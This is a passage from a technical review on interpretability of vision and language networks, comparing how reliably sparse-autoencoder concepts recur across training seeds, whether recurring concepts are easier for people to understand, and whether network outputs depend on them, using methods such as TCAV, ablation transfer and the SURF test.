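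Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six types of SAE on two vision and two language networks, at three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. Between seeds, ConSDL's directions had an average similarity of 0.84, and the codes of matched concepts had a correlation of 0.78. The abstract reports gains of 17.6% and 35.9% over the average of the six SAEs, but the gains over the best SAE on each measure were only 1.9% and 13.3%. ConSDL therefore improved the stability of the codes much more than that of the directions. The comparison did not include Archetypal SAEs.

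The study also shows how duplicates can inflate a recurrence score. On CLIP, with 12,288 concepts, the researchers tested simpler versions of their method:

| Version | Similarity between seeds | Duplicate concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate search for each activation | 0.84 | 9,270 |
| With recalculated codes | 0.85 | 5,564 |
| With recalculated codes and the similarity penalty | 0.78 | 1 |

The complete method has the lowest score because its concepts are all different. If both runs contain a hundred copies of "grass", one-to-one matching finds a hundred very close pairs, although only one concept has returned. When the researchers removed the duplicates, the middle version's score fell. A recurrence score is therefore hard to interpret without a count of duplicates.

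Counting concepts individually is more informative. On CLIP, about 9,000 of ConSDL's 12,288 concepts had an average similarity above 0.7 to their matches in two other runs, compared with about 4,000 for a standard SAE.

Some concepts fail to return because they split. A small ConSDL dictionary had one concept for golden retrievers, and a dictionary four times as large had six related ones, for features such as fur, tails and muzzles. Each of the six had a similarity to the original of between 0.65 and 0.75. One-to-one matching would pair the original with one of the six and count the other five as unrelated. Recurrence tests should therefore use dictionaries of the same size, although concepts can still split. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) cites work in which groups of concepts cover the same subspace in every run although the individual directions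 change.

In Choi and colleagues' tests on artificial data, dictionaries that agreed more between seeds were also closer to the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90 across methods and settings. This is some of the best evidence for using recurrence to judge concepts. But the artificial activations were built as sums of fixed directions, and real activations may not be. The SAEs with a shared start also show that runs can agree for reasons unrelated to the true directions.

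### Comparing what two concepts do

All of these scores compare directions or codes. Li directly tested whether removing a concept's match from another run changes a network's behaviour in the same way as removing the concept itself, which researchers need to know if they remove concepts to change behaviour.

The test takes a concept and its one-to-one match in an SAE trained from another seed. Li subtracts the first concept's contribution from every patch of an image, lets the rest of the network run on, and records how the output changes. Call this change δ. Removing the match from the original activations gives a second change, δ′. The output error is

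ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

with both sums taken over the same images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. For example, if the match has exactly the same effect at half the strength, ε is 0.25 and the pair just passes.

Li used three main settings, which differed in the network, the layer or the size of the dictionary. In each, he trained five SAEs with different seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the order of the training data. He drew 128 concepts from each SAE and matched each concept with one from each of the other four SAEs, for 2,560 pairs per setting. The 500 images for scoring were not used in training.

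| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Average number active per patch | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that passed | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Concepts that passed with all four matches, out of 640 | 50 | 211 | 368 |

The counts hardly changed on 500 new images. The choice of 0.25 as the threshold doesn't affect the order of the settings. With a stricter threshold of 0.1, the share was 7.5% for the first setting and 61% for the last. With a looser threshold of 0.5, the shares were 16% and 75%.

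Three controls show how often a pair would pass by chance. In the first control, the second SAE had fixed random directions and learned only when to activate them. None of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. The second control, run only in the two layer-11 settings, used an SAE trained on random numbers with the same covariance as the real activations. One pair out of 2,560 passed on DINOv2 and none on SigLIP. In the third, Li shuffled the matches between properly trained SAEs, and none of the 4,608 pairs passed. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the two concepts correspond.

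The range from 12% to 70% is harder to explain because the number of active concepts changed along with the layer and dictionary size. Li developed the test on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 concepts, where 41% of pairs passed. Compared with that setup, moving to layer 6 lowered the share to 12%, and halving the dictionary raised it to 70%. The SAEs for layer 6 were far from sparse, with 552 concepts active on an average patch, while Colin and colleagues allowed 38. Li's SAEs also trained on only 4,000 images, so the percentages may not apply to SAEs trained on the whole of ImageNet.

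### Why similar directions can have different effects

A concept's direction determines what it adds to a patch, and its encoder weights determine which patches it is active on and how strongly. Matching concepts by direction ignores where and how strongly they are active, so it can pair a concept that is active on dogs' ears with one that adds the same thing on cats' ears. Removing each of these concepts changes different pictures.

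Li demonstrated this with altered copies of the SAEs that kept every direction but swapped the encoder weights between concepts. Each matched pair therefore had a direction similarity of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs in any setting passed.

The difference between what two concepts add at the layer itself, before the rest of the network runs, depends on three numbers:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

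Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of their codes over all patches, and r is the overall size of the second concept's codes divided by that of the first. If two concepts have the same direction and are each active on ten patches with equal strength, but share only six of those patches, then c = 1, r = 1 and ρ = 0.6, and the error is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8.

| Direction similarity c | Code similarity ρ | Size ratio r | Layer error |
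|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Even when both similarities are 0.9, the error stays above 0.25. With perfectly matching codes and the most favourable size ratio, the error is 1 − c², so two directions need a c of at least 0.87 to get below 0.25. When c is 0.7, the threshold that Choi and colleagues use to count a concept as consistent, the error is at least 0.51. Some of the 9,000 consistent concepts on CLIP would therefore probably fail a test like this one.

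Li checked how well simpler rules predict the outcome of the full test. A rule that requires high similarity of both the directions and the encoder weights was wrong on 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A second rule, which requires a layer error of at most 0.25, was wrong on 23 to 34. He added the second rule after seeing the first results, which would normally make it suspect, but it also made fewer mistakes than the first rule on a new sample of concepts and on new images.

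The few remaining mistakes show that later layers also matter, because they aren't linear and can amplify a small difference between two contributions. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, and the disagreement persisted on a third set of images. Such cases are rare, so it makes sense to screen pairs at the layer, which took about 0.01 seconds per pair on layer 6, and save the full test, which took about 1.08 seconds, for the most important concepts.

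Splitting could explain many of the failures, since a single match can't replace a concept that the other SAE has divided into five. To test this, Li replaced the match with a weighted combination of all the concepts in the second SAE, fitted to reproduce the first concept's contribution. This raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345 on layer 6 and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the setting with the smaller dictionary. Most of the concepts that failed had no good substitute in the other SAE, even when its concepts were combined.

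A pass shows that two concepts do the same thing, but not that what they do is important. The error is relative to the size of the first change, so a pair can pass even if removing either concept barely affects the output. Researchers also remove concepts to study the separate question of whether the network depends on them.

Li also tried to test whether the concepts that pass keep their names, using labelled objects in the images to name them. In every setting, more than 90% of the concepts got no name, which left too few to compare.

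### Concepts defined by example images

Matching isn't necessary when people choose the concept in advance. A researcher collects images with and without a rock, for example, and trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on the two sets. The classifier's weights are the concept's direction, as in TCAV, the method that ACE uses to score importance. Repeating this with other examples or other starting weights gives a second direction for "rock", which can be compared with the first because they share a label.

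Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, defined a score for this case with self-driving cars in mind:

retrieval stability = separability × consistency

Separability is how well the directions distinguish the concept from other concepts, measured by F1 and averaged over the runs. Consistency is the average cosine similarity between the directions from different runs. Multiplying them gives a low score to a direction that returns every time but detects nothing. It is better to report both numbers, because the product doesn't show which one is low. A concept that is easy to detect but whose direction varies between runs, with an F1 of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.5, scores 0.45. So does a concept with a stable direction that detects it poorly, with an F1 of 0.5 and a consistency of 0.9. Mikriukov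 and colleagues found that averaging activations to get shorter concept vectors can make the vectors more stable.

Changing the whole image collection has a much larger effect. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) took one scene-recognition network and learned directions for 32 concepts twice, once from the ADE20k dataset and once from Pascal. The classifiers worked well on both. Given one image with the concept and one without, they ranked the image with the concept higher about 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. Yet the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, and for "rock" it was −0.02.

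Two good classifiers can disagree this much because a layer usually contains more than one signal that identifies a concept. Suppose rocks make two neurons fire and most other things make neither fire. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) then both detect rocks well, although they are perpendicular. If one dataset is full of walls that also activate the second neuron, its classifier will rely on the first. A classifier trained on a dataset with different backgrounds may rely on the second. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that such differences between datasets cause the disagreement. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images.

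To find out how much of the disagreement comes from the datasets, we would also need the similarity between directions learned from two halves of the same dataset. If that similarity were also low, the classifiers would be unstable even when the images came from the same dataset. The consistency part of the retrieval stability score measures something close to this similarity.

Later studies of SAEs have made smaller changes to the data. Fel and colleagues altered 5% or 10% of the dataset and found about as much instability as when they changed the seed. Papadimitriou and colleagues varied the ratio of images to captions from 5:1 to 1:5. The high-energy concepts appeared to stay largely the same, though they judged this from maps of the dictionaries. Neither study replaced one image collection with another, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did, so we don't know whether their stable concepts would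 remain after such a change.

The name given to a concept can also change with the images used, as it did with the word list in the study by Rao and colleagues. Ramaswamy and colleagues also ran Network Dissection on 123 neurons of the same network, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, and 60 of the neurons got very different labels. One was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

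## Whether recurring concepts are easier to understand

When two extractions start from different random weights and both find the same concept, the match may suggest that people will understand the concept, but it doesn't prove that they will. Chance rarely produces the same direction twice, so the concept probably reflects something in the network's activations. The network presumably learned to represent that thing from photographs of things people know, so by this reasoning people should recognise it too.

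Each of these inferences can fail. Runs can agree because they share a starting point, as the archetypal SAEs did. A pattern in the activations can come from the images without the network having learned anything. A network can also learn patterns that people have no words for. Even if the argument holds, it doesn't show that concepts that don't recur are harder to understand.

### A seed check on six vision transformers

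The most direct evidence from vision networks is in an appendix to the study of six vision transformers. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each model with a different random seed. They called a feature stable if its cosine similarity to the closest feature in the second dictionary was above 0.5. They then recalculated each model's median localizability (here on a scale from 0 to 1) using only the stable features.

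| Model | Features that returned | Localizability, all features | Localizability, returning features | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.7% | 0.710 | 0.698 | −0.012 |
| ViT-B | 80.4% | 0.860 | 0.864 | +0.004 |
| SigLIP | 76.6% | 0.714 | 0.743 | +0.029 |
| ViT-S | 64.6% | 0.803 | 0.802 | −0.001 |
| DINOv3 | 50.7% | 0.796 | 0.791 | −0.005 |
| CLIP | 50.1% | 0.797 | 0.764 | −0.033 |

The share of features that recur varies a lot between models, but leaving out those that don't recur changes localizability by at most 0.033. The score falls for four models and rises for two. CLIP and DINOv3 swap places in the ranking, but their scores were only 0.001 apart before. The check is good evidence that the ranking of models doesn't depend on unstable features, which is what it was meant to show.

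It is less informative about whether returning features are easier to locate, because they also count towards the score for all features. This makes the changes smaller than the real difference between the two groups. If medians combined the way averages do, we could estimate that difference as

gap = change / (1 − share that returned)

For SigLIP, this gives 0.029 / 0.234, so returning features would score about 0.12 higher than the rest. For CLIP and DINOv2, they would score about 0.07 lower. The gaps for the other three models are 0.02 or less, and the average over all six is almost zero. These estimates are rough, partly because the shares appear to describe the whole dictionary, while people saw only some of its features. But they suggest that returning features may be noticeably easier to locate in some models and harder in others.

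Six models are too few to show whether models with more returning features are easier to understand overall. The rank correlation between the share of returning features and localizability, calculated from the table, is about −0.26. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.9 to 0.7, so the data fit a strong relationship in either direction or none. The negative sign comes from DINOv2, which has the most returning features and the lowest localizability. Without it, the correlation is +0.30.

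### What the seed check could miss

The threshold of 0.5 is lenient, although it is far above the chance level of about 0.14 for a dictionary of 7,680 directions. By the layer-error formula in the previous section, removing a match with a similarity of 0.5 leaves an error of at least 0.75, three times the limit that Li allowed. Some "stable" features therefore have only a loosely related counterpart. If returning features were easier to understand, including these weak matches would probably make the difference look smaller.

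With only one extra seed, a feature that returns in half of all runs is equally likely to be classed as recurring or non-recurring. Researchers could use more seeds to estimate how often each feature returns, then compare features that almost always return with those that almost never do.

The choice of features also matters, because Colin and colleagues tested only those that contributed strongly to predictions on their 559 images. This selection would probably have excluded many of the low-energy concepts, which rarely returned in the study by Papadimitriou and colleagues. The check therefore compares important features that returned with important features that did not, and the second group may be unusual.

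Colin and colleagues also did not repeat the check for nameability, although they had descriptions for about 300 features per model. A better test would train perhaps 20 SAEs on one vision network and select two groups of features, one that recurs in many of the SAEs and one that recurs in few, matched for how often they are active. People would locate and describe the features without knowing which group each came from.

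### Stable and unstable features in a language model

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured rates of return in this way, but only for language models. Their main experiment used GPT-2, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer, each with 16,384 features and its own starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7.

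About 52% of features returned in at least 95% of the runs, and the researchers call these stable. About 10% returned in at most 5% of the runs and count as unstable. The other 38% were in between, and a test with only one extra seed would classify them as stable or unstable partly by chance.

To find out what the two groups do, the researchers removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than makes up for unstable features being active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Removing the unstable features still had much less effect on how well the SAE rebuilt the activations and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token.

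This supports the idea that recurring features reflect something the network uses. The evidence that they are also easier to understand is weaker. The researchers had another language model, Qwen3-32B, write an explanation of each feature and then use that explanation to predict which new passages would activate the feature. Perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones.

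The explanations also differed in content. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. For example, one unstable feature was active on words that begin with "Tor", and one stable feature was active on reflexive pronouns. Using only the explanations, GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88% accuracy on a test set of 100.

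But a rule such as "words that begin with Tor" is easy to understand, even though it describes a narrower and more superficial pattern than "reflexive pronouns". The higher scores could also be partly due to frequency. The researchers corrected for frequency when they removed features, but they describe no such correction for the explanations.

They also built new SAEs from the features that recurred most often across runs and trained them briefly. The automatic interpretability score was a little higher, at 0.850 compared with 0.818 for an ordinary SAE, but two of the other three benchmark scores fell slightly.

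### When a group of directions returns but its members do not

A feature can fail to recur even though the structure behind it is the same in every training run. In a hypothetical layer with three neurons, each activation is a point in three-dimensional space. The concept of wheels points straight up. The activations for curves all lie in a horizontal plane, and their direction in that plane gives the orientation of the curve. All directions in the plane are equally common.

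One SAE places three directions on the floor, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and represents each curve using the two on either side of it. Another run places them at 60°, 180° and 300°. Both dictionaries reconstruct the curves equally well with equally few active codes, so the training objective favors neither. Each floor direction is 60° from its nearest counterpart in the other run, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none counts as a match at a threshold of 0.7. The upward direction has a similarity of 1 between the runs. Anyone who looked only at matches would conclude that the network reliably represents wheels but not curves, even though both runs found the same floor.

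People might still understand the floor directions, because the top images for each one would show curves at roughly one orientation, which is easy to see and describe. The orientations would just be different in the next run.

Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable features arise this way. They cite *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* by Bhalla and colleagues (2026), who argue on geometric grounds that a concept with several dimensions can have several valid SAE descriptions.

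Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this can happen by creating artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but found the 20 only about a quarter of the time. The plane itself was much more similar between runs than expected by chance.

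The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. The researchers measured effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions a set of directions fills. For unstable features, it was between 59% and 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the same number of stable features. The main directions of the unstable group in one run also described the unstable group in another run well. But this shared region has at least 450 dimensions, and even a random region of that size would capture about 59% of the squared length of an arbitrary direction.

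A classifier provides better evidence that unstable features tend to lie in the same part of the activation space from run to run. The researchers trained it to recognise unstable features in one SAE from their directions alone, and it worked almost as well on another SAE. Its F1 was around 0.7, whereas labelling every feature unstable would score about 0.2. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature comes from a shared subspace.

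This explanation is compatible with Li's results on vision transformers, where combining concepts from a second SAE rarely reproduced the effect of a missing one. In the room example, the code for the direction at 0° is active for curves on either side of it, and no fixed weighting of the other run's three codes matches that activity exactly. Another run can therefore recover the same floor even when no combination of its new directions replaces an old one.

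If recurring directions lie close to many others, a match could also be between two similar but different directions. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether crowding is related to recurrence in Pythia-70m, another language model. Features surrounded by similar features in the same dictionary were more likely to recur, although the researchers had expected isolated features to recur most reliably. In random pairs of one recurring and one non-recurring feature, the recurring one was in the more crowded region 82% of the time.

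Crowding could have produced false matches, so the researchers compared when matched features were active. The median correlation was 0.90 between matched features and at most 0.03 between a feature and its second-best match. At least in this network, most recurring features were the same detector in each run.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

A feature can be interpretable even if the network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) found that SAEs trained on networks with random weights can produce features with plausible automatic explanations. Gerasimov and colleagues, who describe this result, ran a similar control by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many features got high interpretability scores, but very few recurred. The SAEs for the trained network kept a large share of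 stable features across a wide range of thresholds. In this comparison, recurrence distinguished the trained network from the random one, while automatic interpretability did not.

The scoring method may explain some of the high scores. Each feature was tested on 14 passages, only two of which were drawn at random. If the feature was active in the other 12, as the selection method suggests, a judge that always answered "yes" would score at least 86%. The F1 scores in the study by Meissen and colleagues had the same problem.

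Rocchi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that random dictionaries can reach automatic interpretability scores similar to those of trained ones. The directions in a random dictionary don't come from training, so an explanation that fits one can't be evidence that the extraction worked. Rocchi and colleagues suggest checking instead whether a few SAE directions can be added together, with positive weights, to rebuild concepts that people have already labelled. A labelled concept such as "horizontal curve" could be rebuilt in every run even if the individual directions changed.

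The closest result for vision networks in the earlier sections comes from Zimmermann and colleagues. People could interpret the units of their untrained control network better than chance because the units responded to colours, but this control didn't test recurrence.

### Dimensions shared between vision networks

Untrained vision networks can also have dimensions in common. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) looked for dimensions that appear in many networks, a stricter kind of recurrence than finding a concept twice in the same network. They used PCA to split each layer's activations into dimensions. They measured how universal a dimension is by predicting its activity from the activations of each of the other networks and taking the median correlation between predicted and actual values.

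They then predicted the same dimensions from the brain activity of eight people, recorded in a scanner while each person looked at 872 photographs. The average correlation is the dimension's brain similarity. The last two columns of the table give the rank correlation between universality and brain similarity before and after correcting for variance, since dimensions with more variance tend to score higher on both.

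| Set of networks | Dimensions | Correlation | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with different starting weights | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 with different architectures | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 trained on different tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most dimensions in the trained networks were specific to one network and had little in common with brain activity. A few were widely shared and similar to brain activity. Keeping fewer than ten of the most universal dimensions in each network preserved most of its overall similarity to the brain.

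Some dimensions also appeared in all of the untrained networks. Chen and Bonner explain that photographs have regular statistics, so different random filters produce some of the same patterns from them. The untrained set has the highest correlation because its more universal dimensions reliably ranked higher on brain similarity, but their actual brain similarity was much lower than that of the shared dimensions in trained networks. Researchers therefore still need an untrained control to find out whether training produced a recurring dimension.

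Their results also don't show that people can understand the shared dimensions, since activity in a person's visual cortex can track a pattern that the person couldn't point to or describe.

### Reproducible dimensions and human labels

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) did have people label reproducible dimensions. The study used VGG-16, an image classifier, and 24,102 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For 20 million sets of three images, the researchers found the two with the most similar activations in the network's second-to-last layer and treated the third as the odd one out. They then trained a model to predict these choices from a small number of dimensions, constraining each image to have few active dimensions and no negative values.

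This produced 70 reproducible dimensions. The same method found 68 dimensions in 4.7 million choices made by people. The network's dimensions are close to directions in its activations, since a weighted sum of neurons explained at least 75% of the variation in each.

Twelve people labelled the dimensions after seeing the images that scored highest on each. Two experts then classified the dimensions as visual, semantic (about meaning, such as "food"), mixed or unclear. They found six of the network's 70 dimensions unclear (8.57%), compared with five of the 68 dimensions from people (7.35%). The network had many more visual and mixed dimensions, such as "round" or "green and organic", while most of the dimensions from people were semantic.

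These figures suggest that reproducible dimensions are usually understandable, but sorting a dimension into a broad category is an easy test. Someone can tell a dimension is visual without knowing exactly what it responds to. The two experts also rated the network's dimensions as less interpretable overall than those from people, even though both sets were reproducible.

Mahner and colleagues then checked whether the labels were accurate. Heatmaps highlighted parts of the images that fitted the labels, and synthetic images generated to score highly on a dimension usually showed the property people had named. But when they compared the network's dimensions directly with dimensions from people, the network's were less consistent than their labels had suggested. A dimension that seems to represent "round" may also respond to images that people wouldn't call round, or fail to respond to some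 round ones.

We can't tell from the labels whether reproducibility made the dimensions easier to understand, because the experts rated only the 70 that the method kept. Testing this would require the experts to also rate dimensions that appeared in one run but not in others, without knowing which were which.

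## Whether the network's output depends on the concepts people understand

A concept can look the same across images, have an agreed name and reappear on every run without affecting the network's output, because later layers use only part of an earlier layer's activity. To test whether the output depends on a concept, researchers check whether the concept's activity predicts the output, whether a small change in that activity changes the output, or whether removing or inserting the concept does. Prediction is the weakest test because it requires only a correlation.

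### One class score and four concepts

An image classifier's last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the activity in the layer before it. In a hypothetical classifier's score for "police van", the concept "police lettering" has an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5, so it contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. The concept "asphalt" has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0, so it contributes nothing. Most police vans stand on asphalt, so the asphalt concept's activity predicts the class quite well, but the score would stay the same if that activity dropped to zero.

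Sensitivity tests use the gradient, which is how fast the score rises as a concept's activity increases. In this example, the gradient is 1.5 for lettering and 0 for asphalt. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the current activity, which gives 3 and 0. In a linear layer, removing the concept lowers the score by exactly this product, so sensitivity and removal tests agree.

They can disagree in earlier layers, where non-linear steps follow. In the last two rows of this table, the score can't go above 3:

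| Concept | Rule for the score | Activity | Gradient × activity | Score lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering | 1.5a | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Asphalt | 0 × b | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Saturated concept | a, up to 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| One of two redundant concepts | a + c, up to 3 | 3 each | 0 | 0 alone, 3 if both go |

The score depends on every concept in the table except asphalt. But gradient times input misses the saturated and redundant concepts, and removing one concept at a time misses the redundant ones. Redundancy may be why masking an animal's ears hardly changed the classifier's probabilities in *MACE*.

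Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient as the activity rises from zero to its actual value, then multiplying the average by that value. For the saturated concept, the gradient is 1 for the first three-fifths of the rise and 0 after that, so the contribution is 0.6 × 5 = 3. The two redundant concepts get 1.5 each. The contributions always add up to the total change in the score.

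*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that, within an image, the contributions of ResNet-50's neurons to the output were concentrated in fewer places than their activations. This held for other gradient methods and other choices of output. So a neuron can be active in many places where it hardly affects the output, and a heatmap of its activity may draw people's attention to those places.

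### TCAV and the directions it relies on

TCAV, the score that ACE uses to rank its concepts, is a sensitivity test. It starts from a concept's direction v, called the concept activation vector, which consists of the weights of a linear classifier trained on example images. For each image x of a class k, the researcher then computes

S(x) = ∇fₖ(x) · v

where ∇fₖ(x) is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. S(x) is the rate at which the score changes as the activation moves towards the concept. The TCAV score is the share of images for which S(x) is above zero.

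The TCAV score is the share of images with a positive value, so it ignores the size of the effect. If five images have values of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and −2, the score is 80%, although the average effect is negative. In the layer just before a linear output, the gradient of the class score is the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0% or 100%.

The score also depends on whether v represents the concept. Researchers often check this by measuring how accurately the classifier recognises the concept in new images, but Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed in *Probing the Probes* that this accuracy is poor evidence that v represents the concept.

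For the concept "horse", for instance, they trained a classifier on ResNet50 activations from 50 images labelled as containing a horse and 50 labelled as not containing one. They then ran it on more images without the horse label until they had 50 that it mistook for horses, and trained a second classifier to separate these mistakes from other images without the label. Across 148 kinds of object, classifiers trained this way, without any images labelled as containing the object, still recognised it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary classifiers and 50% for guessing.

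The two directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Directions for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear in similar scenes, had a similarity of only 0.44. Ordinary classifiers therefore seem to rely heavily on things that appear alongside the object. For example, images generated to match the "car" direction showed vegetation and road.

Some of the overlap could come from labelling mistakes. If annotators missed a few horses, the procedure would tend to pick exactly those photographs, and the second classifier would learn from real horses. But another experiment supports the same conclusion. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random pictures, the accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell from 83% to 55%. Classifiers trained to match the object's outline started lower, at 63%, but fell only to 59%. Objects on random backgrounds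 look unnatural, which may explain part of the drop.

A high TCAV score for "horse" may therefore partly reflect the network's use of pasture. The direction for "dog" did capture something relevant. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues moved activations towards "dog", the probability of dog breeds rose about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes, as we would expect for an irrelevant concept.

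Dog breeds didn't stand out in several of the late layers, even though linear classifiers generally separate concepts better in later layers. A researcher who tested only one of those layers might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use dog features to recognise dogs.

### Removing and inserting parts of an image

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's importance ranking by changing the images, using two measures they adapted from work on single pixels. The smallest sufficient set is the smallest group of concepts from which the network can predict the right class. The smallest destroying set is the smallest group whose removal makes the prediction wrong. The two sets differ when concepts are redundant. If either the tyres or the police logo is enough to identify a van, each is a sufficient set on its own, but a destroying set has to include both.

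One experiment assigned each segment of 1,000 ImageNet validation images to the closest concept, then removed or added concepts in order of importance. With only the top five concepts visible, the network reached about 80% of its original accuracy. Removing those five made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

In another experiment, researchers pasted segments of each class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly. For more than half of the classes, it classified over 40% correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. A few patches of zebra skin, without a zebra's shape, are enough for the network to answer "zebra". These concepts can therefore produce the right answer, but the network may also rely on others in a real photograph.

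Later studies often plot deletion and insertion curves, which show accuracy as concepts are removed from the image or added back. If the importance ranking is right, accuracy should drop steeply at the start of a deletion curve and rise steeply at the start of an insertion curve. Ghorbani and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of concepts and compared their ranking with a random order, but an important concept may also cover more of the image. Comparing the two orders at equal image area would show how much of the effect comes from covering more pixels.

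Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, consider deletion tests unreliable. There is no clear way to delete a concept. A grey patch, which ACE uses, has its own colour and outline and may also disturb other concepts. The altered image may also be unlike anything in the training data, and a network can behave unpredictably on such images. Removing a concept from the activations, as Li did in his output test, avoids the grey patch but may produce activations that no real image would cause.

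These objections make deletion results harder to interpret, but not useless. If removing an important concept lowers accuracy far more than removing a random area of the same size, the strangeness of the altered images probably doesn't fully explain the drop.

### Rebuilding the output from the concepts

Kumar and Ahuja propose a test called SURF that leaves the image unchanged. It measures how well someone could calculate the network's output from the concepts and importance scores in an explanation. For each class i, it predicts the score as

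ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ zᵢₖ

where zᵢₖ is the activity of concept k and αᵢₖ is its importance. SURF then compares the predictions with the network's real scores for all classes, and not just for the winning one.

One of its two error measures converts the scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, which is at most 1. If the network gives 0.9 to "fox" and 0.1 to "dog", and the explanation gives 0.7 and 0.3, the error is (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2.

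The researchers checked the test on explanations whose quality they already knew. The error was 0 when the concepts were the classifier's own weights, 0.862 when the importance scores were random, and 0.883 when the concepts were random too. Two older measures failed this check. One gave a perfect result even with random importance scores because it doesn't use them. The other trains a small network to turn concepts back into activations, and one version of it gave a fully random explanation a better score than the perfect one.

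They then compared seven extraction methods on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the objects in a dataset called Caltech-101, with five concepts per class:

| Method | Error | Same top class as the network | Rank correlation of class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
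| C-SHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Random concepts | 0.883 | 1.3% | 0.000 |

ICE and CRAFT use non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), while MCD and HU-MCD let a concept span several dimensions of the layer. With five of the seven methods, the explanation usually predicts the right class but estimates the probabilities poorly. CRAFT's explanations match the network's top class 91% of the time, but the error in their probability estimates is about as large as with random concepts.

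Part of the error may come from SURF multiplying CRAFT's importance scores by the concepts' activity. These scores are Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output each concept accounts for. They aren't weights, so there is no reason to expect the products to give a class score. The rank correlation, which ignores overall scale, is also low, but differences in scale between classes can still lower it.

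The ranking of methods also changes with the task. On a network that recognises facial attributes, MCD's explanations were 97% accurate, compared with 82% for the SAE's. On a network that estimates people's ages, the SAE's explanations were off by an average of 3.7 years.

SURF only works on the last layer, and it tests a set of concepts together, so a good score doesn't show that each one matters. It also can't show that people understand the concepts. The perfect explanation in the check above has one direction per class, which represents whatever raises that class's score. The top images for one direction might all show foxes without revealing anything about how the network recognises them. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF together with a test of interpretability.

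### Selective neurons

Researchers compared how neurons respond with how much the output depends on them well before SAEs were common. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues (*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*) and Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (*On the importance of single directions for generalization*) both removed neurons from trained networks. Morcos and colleagues studied class selectivity, which is how much a neuron's responses differ between classes. One might expect neurons that respond mainly to one class to matter most to a classifier.

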